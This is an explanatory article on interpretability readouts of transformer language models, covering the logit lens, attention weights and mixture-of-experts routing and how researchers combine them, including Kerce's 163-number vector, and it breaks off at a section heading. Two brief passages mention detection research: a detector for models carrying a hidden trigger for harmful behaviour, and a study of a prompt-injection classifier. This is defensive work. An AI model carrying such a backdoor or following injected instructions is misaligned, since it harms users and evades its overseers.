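# Combining interpretability readouts into one description of how a language model processes each token

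## How a transformer processes a token, and three ways to read it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Almost all such models are transformers, in which each token passes through a stack of similar layers. Anyone with a model's weights can record every number computed along the way, but the numbers mean little to a person, and there are a great many of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, has 24 layers and carries a vector of 2,880 numbers for every token from each layer to the next.

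Interpretability researchers study this activity with readouts, which are measurements computed from a model's internals for people to interpret. Each readout captures only part of the computation, so several research groups, most of them in 2025 and 2026, have combined two or more readouts into one description of a token or an answer, hoping to find recurring ways a model computes. Judging whether this works requires some knowledge of what happens inside a layer.

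### One token through one layer

Take the text "The capital of Peru is" and suppose that each of its five words is one token. At the last position, "is", the model has to predict the next token, and a good prediction is "Lima".

The model starts by looking up a stored vector for "is". This vector begins the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward block. Writing $x^{\ell}$ for the stream after layer $\ell$:

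$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(N(x^{\ell-1})), \qquad m^{\ell} = \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(N(x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell})), \qquad x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $N$ is a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard size. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything written so far. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from individual components.

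Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention head computes three short vectors at every position from the normalised stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the comparisons into weights:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

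where $d$ is the length of the query (64 in gpt-oss-20b). This way of turning scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 is the softmax, and it comes up again below. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream. In the running example, a head with a large weight on "Peru" copies something computed at "Peru" into the stream at "is".

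The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In its classic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original length.

Mixture-of-experts models replace this single block with many smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. A small component called the router picks which. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the router gives each expert $E_i$ a score $s_i$, the layer keeps the experts with the highest scores, and the output is a weighted sum:

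$$m = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(s_j)}$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $x$ is the normalised stream that enters the block, and $g_i$ is the gate weight of expert $i$. The formula for $g_i$ is the one gpt-oss uses; some other models take the softmax over all experts before choosing. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and runs 4 per token, so about 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters take part in any one prediction. The word "expert" misleads a little. Herbst and colleagues found that experts in the models they studied mostly handle narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code, and not whole subjects such as biology.

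After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Three readouts

The logit lens applies that final step early. For a stream $x^{\ell}$ taken from the middle of the model, it computes

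$$\mathrm{lens}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, N_{\mathrm{final}}(x^{\ell}))$$

and so shows which next token the model would favour if the remaining layers did not exist. The idea comes from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*, who tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that the intermediate results mostly made sense. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed the continuation "oreceptor" and in later layers the correct "oregressive". Nothing guarantees this in advance. As the post points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly the same outputs and leave the lens with nonsense. nostalgebraist's tentative explanation was that adding small updates to a running vector tends to keep all layers in the same coordinates. Researchers have since built variants, among them the tuned lens, which learns a correction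 for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation by its estimated effect on the output; *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares their formulas.

The logit lens returns one probability per vocabulary entry for each token at each layer. For gpt-oss-20b, that is 201,088 numbers per layer, or about 4.8 million per token across all layers. These numbers contain no more information than the 2,880-number vectors they are computed from, and hardly anyone looks at all of them. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display as a grid of layers against token positions, with each cell showing the top token and one summary number, such as its probability.

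The model already computes attention weights as it processes a token, so reading them takes no extra computation. The readout for one head at position $t$ is the list $A_{t,1}, \dots, A_{t,t}$, one weight for each position so far. gpt-oss-20b has 64 heads in each of 24 layers, so the fifth token of a text has 7,680 weights. The number grows with position, although heads in alternate layers reach back only 128 tokens. The changing length makes it hard to compare tokens at different positions, so researchers often replace each list with a summary, commonly its entropy, which is low when a few positions hold most of the weight and high when the weight is spread out.

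The expert-routing readout is much smaller. For each token and layer, it consists of the chosen experts and their gate weights. In gpt-oss-20b, the router chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which makes 96 choices per token. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) drops the gate weights and records only which experts ran, as a row of 32 zeros and ones per layer with four ones. Even in that form, a single layer allows 35,960 different sets. Models with ordinary feed-forward blocks have no router, so this readout isn't available for them.

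The table shows what the three readouts might return for "is" in the running example. All the numbers are invented, for an imaginary model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer. The attention column shows only one head per layer.

| Layer | Logit lens: top token (probability) | One head's weights on The / capital / of / Peru / is | Chosen experts (gate weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | "the" (0.08) | 0.52 / 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.12 / 0.18 | 3 (0.41), 17 (0.27), 8 (0.20), 29 (0.12) |
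| 14 | "located" (0.15) | 0.11 / 0.24 / 0.03 / 0.55 / 0.07 | 21 (0.48), 5 (0.29), 30 (0.14), 12 (0.09) |
| 24 | "Lima" (0.91) | 0.61 / 0.06 / 0.03 / 0.09 / 0.21 | 9 (0.38), 2 (0.31), 27 (0.19), 14 (0.12) |

The gate weights at layer 14 would follow from router scores of 2.4, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 for the four chosen experts. At layer 24 the logit lens is exact, since it matches the model's real output. The numbers in the table are compatible with a head at layer 14 fetching "Peru" and expert 21 then supplying the name of the capital, but they don't establish that this happens. An attention weight gives the share that a head draws from a position, not what it carries over, and a gate weight doesn't show what the expert outputs.

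*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) includes a real display of this kind, a grid for DeepSeekMoE. In each layer, this model picks 6 of 64 experts for each token and also runs two further experts on every token. Each cell shows the logit lens's top token, and cells for single experts also show the expert's number and weight.

### Joint representations and computational modes

Readers of such a grid have to combine the measurements themselves. A joint representation combines several measurements of the same token or answer into one vector, path or graph. The simplest way to make one is to concatenate the measurements. *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) does this for each prediction, with layer-by-layer probabilities followed by summaries of what each attention head did. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026)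 instead links the experts chosen for a token in successive layers into a path, then groups tokens with identical paths.

Combining readouts only makes sense if they can disagree, and there is evidence that they do. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares the entropy of the next-token prediction with the entropy of the attention weights for the same tokens. Some tokens had an uncertain prediction but attention concentrated on a few positions, while others were easy to predict even though attention was diffuse. Neither measurement can therefore replace the other, though a second measurement can differ from the first and still be useless for the question at hand.

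Many of these projects look for computational modes, which are recurring ways of processing shared by tokens that may differ in meaning. The predictions of "Lima" above and of "yen" after "The currency of Japan is" might belong to one mode, if the model uses the country's name and then reaches both answers at a similar depth. Two correct predictions can also belong to different modes, and the final output alone does not reveal the difference. In most of nostalgebraist's examples, the model's eventual answer already ranked high by the middle layers. But when GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from an earlier sentence, it reached that answer only in the very last layers.

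Much interpretability research studies what information is present in a model rather than how the model reached its prediction. A standard method is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's internal vectors. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information can be recovered. It may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

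Sparse autoencoders also mainly show what information is present in an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a longer list $z$ in which only a few entries, called features, are active, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list. In the basic version, training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises active features. Many of the features match ideas that people can name. Kerce objects that they encode what the model represents at some point and not how the model processes it. A description of the route is also limited, because a measured pattern of depths, weights and experts may accompany a prediction without causing it. An experiment is needed to test whether the pattern is a cause.

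### Grouping, scoring and testing

Researchers usually start looking for modes with clustering, which groups items by how close they are in a representation, without using labels. The k-means method, for example, places a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats until little changes. It returns the chosen number of groups even if the data contain no real groups. Closeness also depends on scale. If a joint vector holds 5 numbers from the logit lens and 500 from attention, attention will dominate the grouping unless someone reweights the parts.

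The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings of the same items. It starts from $R$, the share of all pairs of items on which the groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. It then corrects for $E$, the agreement expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Two groupings that score near 0 differ, but so would two random groupings.

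When cases have labels, such as answers marked correct or incorrect, the usual measure of a score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Barez and colleagues report an example from work on models with a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. A simple detector that used the model's internal vectors scored triggered inputs above ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. A detector can do this well without identifying what causes the behaviour.

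Attribution estimates how much an internal component contributed to a given output. Since the residual stream is a sum, one method computes how much the vector added by a head or expert raises or lowers the logit of a particular token, say "Lima". Another uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a component. Gradients take little compute, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a quick way to rank components before more compute-intensive causal tests.

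The basic causal test is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component, such as a head or an expert, often by setting its output to zero, and measure how the prediction changes. If the probability of "Lima" falls sharply, the component mattered for that prediction. If nothing changes, the component may still have contributed, because other parts of the model can sometimes produce the same result without it.

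Researchers also use "ablation" to mean dropping a group of measurements, such as all the attention summaries, from a joint representation and checking how much worse the clusters or the AUC become. Because the model itself is unchanged, this tests whether the attention summaries add anything to the description, but can't show whether attention caused the behaviour.

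## What each readout leaves out

Researchers have tested what the logit lens, the attention weights and the expert choices each leave out. These omissions are not independent, because all three readouts come from the same computation.

### The logit lens

The model's real output depends on the state $x^{\ell}$ and on everything that later layers add to it:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \, N_{\mathrm{final}}\Big(x^{\ell} + \sum_{k>\ell} (a^{k} + m^{k})\Big)$$

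The logit lens reads the state at a given layer as if later layers added nothing to it, so it leaves out what those layers do with that state. It also can't show which head or expert made the state favour a given token, because the state is a running total of their outputs.

*PatchLens* gives an example of the second gap. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens at "Tower" in layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so later layers produced "Paris" from the state even though the lens ranked "France" higher.

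A model can also answer a question wrongly when the right answer is readable inside it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines questions that models answered wrongly. The right answer was readable with the logit lens for 23.2% to 41.8% of these questions, depending on the model, and with a tuned reader for 33.3% to 42.5%. Of the questions where at least one reader found the right answer, both found it in only 36% to 59%, so whether a model counts as having had the answer depends partly on the reader used.

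Researchers also apply the lens to the output of a single component, where it can mislead in another way. A component may matter because a later head transforms its output, or because it changes where a later head attends. In those cases, multiplying its output directly by the unembedding matrix picks up a side effect, which *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls an illusory interpretation. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, found a similar problem with toxic language. They trained lenses for six kinds of activation in each layer, then ranked the six by how much toxicity the lenses detected and again by how much intervening on each reduced toxic output. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the rankings had a correlation of −0.43. With only six items, that correlation is weak evidence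 by itself, but the individual cases are more informative. The lenses detected the least toxicity in the outputs of feed-forward blocks, yet modifying those outputs reduced toxic output the most. Modifying the inputs to those blocks, where the lenses detected a lot of toxicity, made the model more toxic.

The plain logit lens barely works on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions before layer 21 in an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token. They also measured the lens's bias, meaning that it systematically gives more probability to some vocabulary items than the final layer does. The bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of a small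 and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

Their repair, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction before decoding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{lens}(A_{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The vector $b_{\ell}$ represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_{\ell}$ translates between the coordinates of layer $\ell$ and those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution. Training the lens this way greatly reduced the bias and improved predictions at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also found that directions in the state that strongly affected the lens tended to strongly affect the model.

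A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may show an answer that the model has not yet computed. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that the developers of the Jacobian lens saw tuned lenses "skip ahead" of intermediate steps in this way.

Any fitted lens also depends on the text used to fit it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Readout Prism* with the Jacobian lens, which averages the sensitivity of the output over a set of texts. They fitted one version on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London). Across the layers they tested, the two versions disagreed on the top token for 51% to 80% of 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B they disagreed for 64% to 100%,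 compared with 1% to 10% when the researchers refitted a lens on fresh texts in the same language.

Researchers have taken English readings of a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model works in English internally. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across layers was Latin under one lens and Chinese under the other, so the reading alone can't settle whether it does. This disagreement was less frequent with 300 fitting texts. The two lenses' readings were still related. He et al. broke each token's score into contributions from features shared across the vocabulary. Where the two lenses' top tokens differed, the largest contribution still came from the same feature in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral.

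The plain logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't fitted to a corpus. It still shares a coarser problem, which is that each vocabulary token has only one row in $W_U$, so "bug" gets a single score whether the text is about insects or software.

### Attention weights

An attention head adds $\sum_s A_{t,s}\,\tilde v_s$ to the residual stream at position $t$, where $\tilde v_s$ is the value vector at position $s$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The attention readout includes the weights $A_{t,s}$ but omits the vectors $\tilde v_s$, so two heads with identical attention weights look the same in this readout even though they can add entirely different vectors to the stream.

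A well-known dispute about how much this matters began with a different kind of network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions and then pool the results with one set of attention weights. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. The rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.37 on movie reviews and 0.20 on questions about news articles, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the model's output stayed at 0.01 under a set that Jain and Wallace constructed to highlight "was" instead.

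Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the trained network alone, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. And if attention offers one explanation among several, finding another doesn't refute it.

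They then tested whether the attention weights carry information by passing them to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On movie reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It reached only 0.700 with weights from a rival network, which they had trained to make the same predictions with different attention. On one of the four datasets, medical notes about anaemia, the rival weights did just as well as the originals. They dropped two further datasets because the original classifier hardly needed attention on them.

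These findings are compatible because attention weights can carry information about which words matter without identifying the cause of a prediction. This is probably because the vector at a word's position already contains information from its neighbours, so a network can get the same content from several places. In Jain and Wallace's comparison, a simpler encoder without this mixing gave much higher correlations (0.65 on the same movie reviews). Transformers mix information across positions at every layer, so they should have the same problem, but the 2019 experiments don't show this. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers, not from models that generate text.

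More recent work mostly tries to measure what a head delivers. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of position $s$ to a head's output $o_t$ as

$$c_{t,s} = A_{t,s} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_s\|}{\|o_t\|} \cdot \cos(o_t, \tilde v_s)$$

The second factor is the relative size of the vector that the head takes from $s$, and the third is that vector's alignment with the total. Contributions sum to 1 over positions, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads often put a large share of their weight on the first token of the text, a pattern called an attention sink, although that token contributes very little to the output. To compare measures, Cunningham and Muça Cirone deleted the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Deletions based on their measure did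 the most damage in all four models, and those based on raw attention did the least. They left sink tokens out of the main comparison because deleting them distorts the results for the attention-based measures. They also argue that sinks serve to dampen what other tokens contribute by opposing it. A token that contributes little to the total may therefore still have an effect.

The formula measures a contribution to the head's own output, whatever that output does next. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure instead how far the head pushes towards the right answer $y$. Their score is

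$$\phi_{t,s} = A_{t,s}\; u_y \cdot \tilde v_s$$

where $u_y$ is the row of $W_U$ for $y$. They illustrate it with a long text in which a passage mentioning the Eiffel Tower implies that the answer to a question is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another has a weight of only 0.08 and raises the answer's logit by 1.3. A ranking by attention picks the wrong head.

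Gema and colleagues then ranked heads by how much more they contribute from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text, and ablated the top 50 in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with an average. The model's score on questions of this kind fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the 50 heads chosen by the best earlier attention-based method lowered it only to 0.292. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of $\phi$, because the two methods differ in more than one respect. When they kept their own procedure but used plain attention weights in place of $\phi$, the score fell to 0.148. Across six models, $\phi$ did clearly better on three and about the same on two, while on Gemma-3-27B the heads chosen by plain attention were more important. Attention weights therefore contain much of the relevant information, but they are less reliable than a measure that includes the head's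 output. Like the logit lens, $\phi$ counts only a head's direct effect on the answer and misses effects that pass through later layers.

Attention weights sometimes don't show the difference of interest. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a model instructed not to use a certain word. Attention to the instruction was nearly the same whether the model obeyed or failed, but the contributions to the forbidden word's logit differed. The feed-forward blocks added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. A joint representation that recorded the instruction only through attention weights would barely distinguish the two outcomes.

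A combined measure can do better or worse than one of its parts. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. They scored each head by multiplying its push on the decision by its share of the residual stream, then ablated the six top heads. A larger drop in F1 means the score found more important heads. When they selected heads on correctly detected attacks, F1 dropped by 0.014 with the combined score and 0.009 with the push alone. When they selected heads on harmless inputs, it dropped by 0.009 with the combined score and 0.015 with the push alone.

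### Expert routing

It is easy to put an upper limit on what routing can record. The 35,960 possible sets of experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b amount to

$$\log_2 \binom{32}{4} = \log_2 35{,}960 \approx 15.1 \ \text{bits}$$

or about 363 bits over all 24 layers. The state that enters the router has 2,880 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 46,080 bits in a single layer. Much of this is fine numerical detail of no consequence, so the ratio of 3,000 to 1 overstates the loss, but the loss is still large. The same calculation for four other models uses the expert counts listed by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*:

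| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Bits per layer | Layers with routing | Upper limit in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 4.8 | 32 | 154 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 15.1 | 24 | 363 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 32.0 | 16 | 513 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 26.2 | 26 | 680 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 40.4 | 48 | 1,938 |

A model would reach these limits only if it used every set of experts equally often and chose independently at each layer, and neither is realistic. Gate weights, if recorded, add some information. Routing compresses the state severely, but it could still hold enough information to identify the token. Identifying one token in gpt-oss's vocabulary of 201,088 takes 17.6 bits, which is slightly more than one layer's choices can hold but much less than the few hundred bits that 24 layers can.

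The limit says how much routing can record, not which part of the state it depends on. The router gives expert $i$ the score $s_i = r_i \cdot N(x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell})$, where $r_i$ is a learned vector, so any part of the state at right angles to all of these vectors has no effect on the choice, a division that *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* works out in full. Li and colleagues split the score by origin. The stream is a sum, so the score is one too:

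$$s_i = r_i \cdot \bar N(x^{0}) + \sum_{k \le \ell} r_i \cdot \bar N(a^{k}) + \sum_{k < \ell} r_i \cdot \bar N(m^{k})$$

The first term comes from the token's starting vector, the second from attention and the third from earlier expert layers. $\bar N$ rescales every part by the factor that the router applies to the whole. Each attention term can be split further by head and source position, and each expert term by individual expert. A part that raises every expert's score equally doesn't change which experts the router chooses, so Li and colleagues measure a part's influence by how much its scores vary between experts.

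In OLMoE, the token's starting vector strongly affected which experts the first two layers chose, but its influence then faded quickly. Earlier expert layers usually influenced the router more than attention did, except near the bottom of the model. A few experts affected routing many layers later. When Li and colleagues removed one layer 1 expert's contribution from the router scores of layers 5, 10 and 15, the ranking of the chosen experts shifted much more than when they removed any other layer 1 expert's contribution. In sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the attention heads that help the model produce "Mary" influenced the router more than heads with no clear role in the task. For a fixed pair of tokens, one attending to the other, the pattern of influence on the router across layers and heads resembled that of the attention weights.

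The removal experiment is a small causal test, and most of the other results are decompositions of a score. Together with the architecture, these results still establish that the readouts are linked. What attention moves into the stream helps determine which experts run, and those experts' outputs change later attention, later routing and every later logit-lens reading. The lens and the router also take dot products of almost the same vector, the lens with the rows of $W_U$ and the router with the vectors $r_i$. If an expert's vector points in nearly the same direction as a token's row, knowing that the expert was chosen adds little information beyond that token's score.

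Agreement between readouts is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the readouts are not independent of each other. This applies, for example, when fifty attention measurements and fifty routing measurements produce the same clusters.

### Three tokens that need all three readouts

Each readout can be necessary even if it partly overlaps with the others. As an example, we give the imaginary model from before three prompts, each ending in "is". The numbers are again invented.

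| Prompt | Layer where the answer first ranks top | One head's weight on the country, layer 14 | Experts chosen, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Peru is | 17 | 0.55 | 5, 12, 21, 30 |
| The currency of Japan is | 14 | 0.40 | 2, 7, 18, 26 |
| The language of Brazil is | 20 | 0.25 | 5, 7, 18, 21 |

Suppose two tokens count as similar on the lens if their answers appear at most 4 layers apart, on attention if their weights differ by at most 0.2, and on experts if they share at least two. Peru and Japan are similar on the lens and on attention but share no experts. Peru and Brazil are similar on the lens and share experts 5 and 21, but their attention weights differ by 0.30. Japan and Brazil are similar on attention and share experts 7 and 18, but their answers appear six layers apart. Each pair differs on only one readout, so leaving out any one of the three makes a pair indistinguishable.

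The example works only because similarity is a matter of degree. If the lens readings for Peru exactly equalled those for both Japan and Brazil, then the readings for Japan and Brazil would also be equal, and the lens could not separate them. An example with exact matches needs a fourth token. The projects that follow use clustering, which relies on degrees of similarity, so the three-token version is the relevant one. It shows that three readouts can draw more distinctions than two can, but not that the extra distinctions matter for behaviour.

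### Why not use the full activations?

All of these measurements are functions of the model's activations, so the readouts contain no information that the activations lack. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) shows that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions for this hold for GPT-2, so each of its last-layer states corresponds to exactly one text. In principle, one could recover the text, run the model again and read off every attention weight and expert choice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the full output distribution. At the last layer, then, decoding into the vocabulary loses less information than keeping only the top token or two.

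Information theory gives the general rule. For a summary $f(h)$ of activations $h$ and any property $Y$, such as whether an answer is wrong,

$$I(Y; f(h)) \le I(Y; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No combination of readouts can contain more about $Y$ than the activations do.

Activations can contain information that is hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes this problem for text, where there is only one right answer but computing it efficiently is difficult. Clustering has a similar problem because it uses distances, which in raw activations reflect whatever varies most. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions dominated the variation between states in Pythia 12B from layer 4 on. After those dimensions, the variation largely reflects which word the token is and what the text is about,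 and raw activations tend to cluster by type of word.

A description meant to identify computational modes should group tokens by how the model processes them, so it has to discard content such as whether the answer is Peru or Japan. One way to do this is to record the layer at which the answer first ranks top, without recording the answer itself. Another is to record how concentrated the attention is, without recording which word receives it.

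The same step can discard information about the mechanism. The two heads in the Eiffel Tower example could have equally concentrated attention while only one supplies the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) distinguishes two ways a head's output in a particular text can depart from its average. The head may distribute its attention unusually, or the vectors it collects may carry unusual content from the context. A summary of attention weights can detect only the first.

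A summary can also preserve word identity. Li and colleagues found that the scores experts receive from a token's starting vector group largely by part of speech, and that these scores matter most in the first layers. A joint representation that includes early routing may therefore sort tokens into nouns and function words while appearing to describe how the model processes them. Researchers can check for this by comparing the clusters with word type. They can also train a classifier on the full activations to measure how much of their information about an outcome the summary keeps.

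## A vector of 163 measurements for each prediction

Kerce made the most direct attempt to combine layer-by-layer predictions with attention weights, describing each next-token prediction of a small transformer with one vector of 163 measurements. Kerce clustered the vectors to look for computational modes, and trained two versions of the model to see whether a change in training makes the modes easier to find and control.

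### Three rules and four blocks

Kerce set three rules for the measurements. They should not depend on which words appear, so two predictions with the same probabilities and attention patterns get the same vector whether the text mentions a cat or a dog. They should not depend on absolute position either, so the vector includes a head's largest attention weight but not the position that receives it. Finally, they should preserve the order of the layers, so a prediction that settles at layer 1 lies closer to one that settles at layer 2 than to one that settles at layer 5.

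For a model with $L$ layers, numbered from 0, and $H$ heads in each, the vector has four blocks. The trajectory block follows the model's final prediction back through the layers. At layer $\ell$, $p^{\ell}$ is the probability of that token if it ranks first there, and 0 otherwise. Kerce also computes its margin over the second-highest probability, $p_2^{\ell}$, and any drop since the previous layer:

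$$m^{\ell} = p^{\ell} - p_2^{\ell}, \qquad \delta^{\ell} = \max(0,\; p^{\ell-1} - p^{\ell})$$

Layer 0 has no drop, so this block has $3L-1$ numbers.

The stability block has two. One is the depth at which the prediction settles,

$$k^* = \min\{k : \hat y^{\ell} = \hat y^{L-1} \text{ for all } \ell \ge k\}$$

where $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the top token at layer $\ell$. The other, $\kappa$, is the longest unbroken run of layers whose top token is the correct next token.

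The remaining two blocks describe attention. Each head in Kerce's models has a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that scales the head's output for each token. Kerce multiplies the head's attention weights by this factor. The head-activation block contains each head's largest gated weight on an earlier token. The head-entropy block measures how spread out these weights are after they are rescaled to sum to 1. If a head's largest gated weight is below 0.1, Kerce sets its entropy to 0, because rescaling would amplify noise.

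Kerce takes the attention measurements at only two layers, the one where the prediction settles and the last one. Each time, though, the vector reserves a slot for every head in the model, and the slots of all other layers hold zeros. With six layers of six heads, the total is

$$\underbrace{17}_{\text{trajectory}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{2 \times 36}_{\text{head activation}} + \underbrace{2 \times 36}_{\text{head entropy}} = 163$$

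### A small vector by hand

A model with 3 layers of 2 heads needs only 8 + 2 + 12 + 12 = 34 numbers. In an example with invented readings, the model predicts "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is". At layer 0, the top token is "the" at 0.25, and the runner-up is at 0.10. At layer 1, the top token is "Lima" at 0.70, and the runner-up is at 0.10. At layer 2, the last, "Lima" is still on top at 0.60, and the runner-up is at 0.25. The prediction therefore settles at layer 1, and the vector includes only the heads of layers 1 and 2.

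| Layer, head | Weights on The / capital / of / Peru / is | Gate | Largest gated weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.56 / 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0.40 / 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| 2, 1 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.26 |

For the head in the top row, the largest gated weight is 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.42. The head's entropy leaves out the weight on "is", because Kerce counts only earlier tokens. The other four weights rescale to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, so the entropy is $-(3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.7 \ln 0.7) = 0.94$. The next head spreads its attention evenly, but its largest gated weight is below 0.1, so its entropy is set to 0.

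The whole vector is then as follows, with bars between the slots of different layers.

| Part of the vector | Values |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Lima" where it ranks first | 0, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Margin | −0.10, 0.60, 0.35 |
| Drop | 0, 0.10 |
| $k^*$ and $\kappa$ | 1, 2 |
| Largest weights, settling layer | 0, 0 \| 0.42, 0.08 \| 0, 0 |
| Largest weights, last layer | 0, 0 \| 0, 0 \| 0.20, 0.27 |
| Entropies, settling layer | 0, 0 \| 0.94, 0 \| 0, 0 |
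| Entropies, last layer | 0, 0 \| 0, 0 \| 1.21, 1.26 |

Neither "Lima" nor "Peru" appears in the vector. Most of the attention slots are empty. Which ones are empty depends on the layer where the prediction settled, and this affects the clusters.

### Two models that differ in one loss

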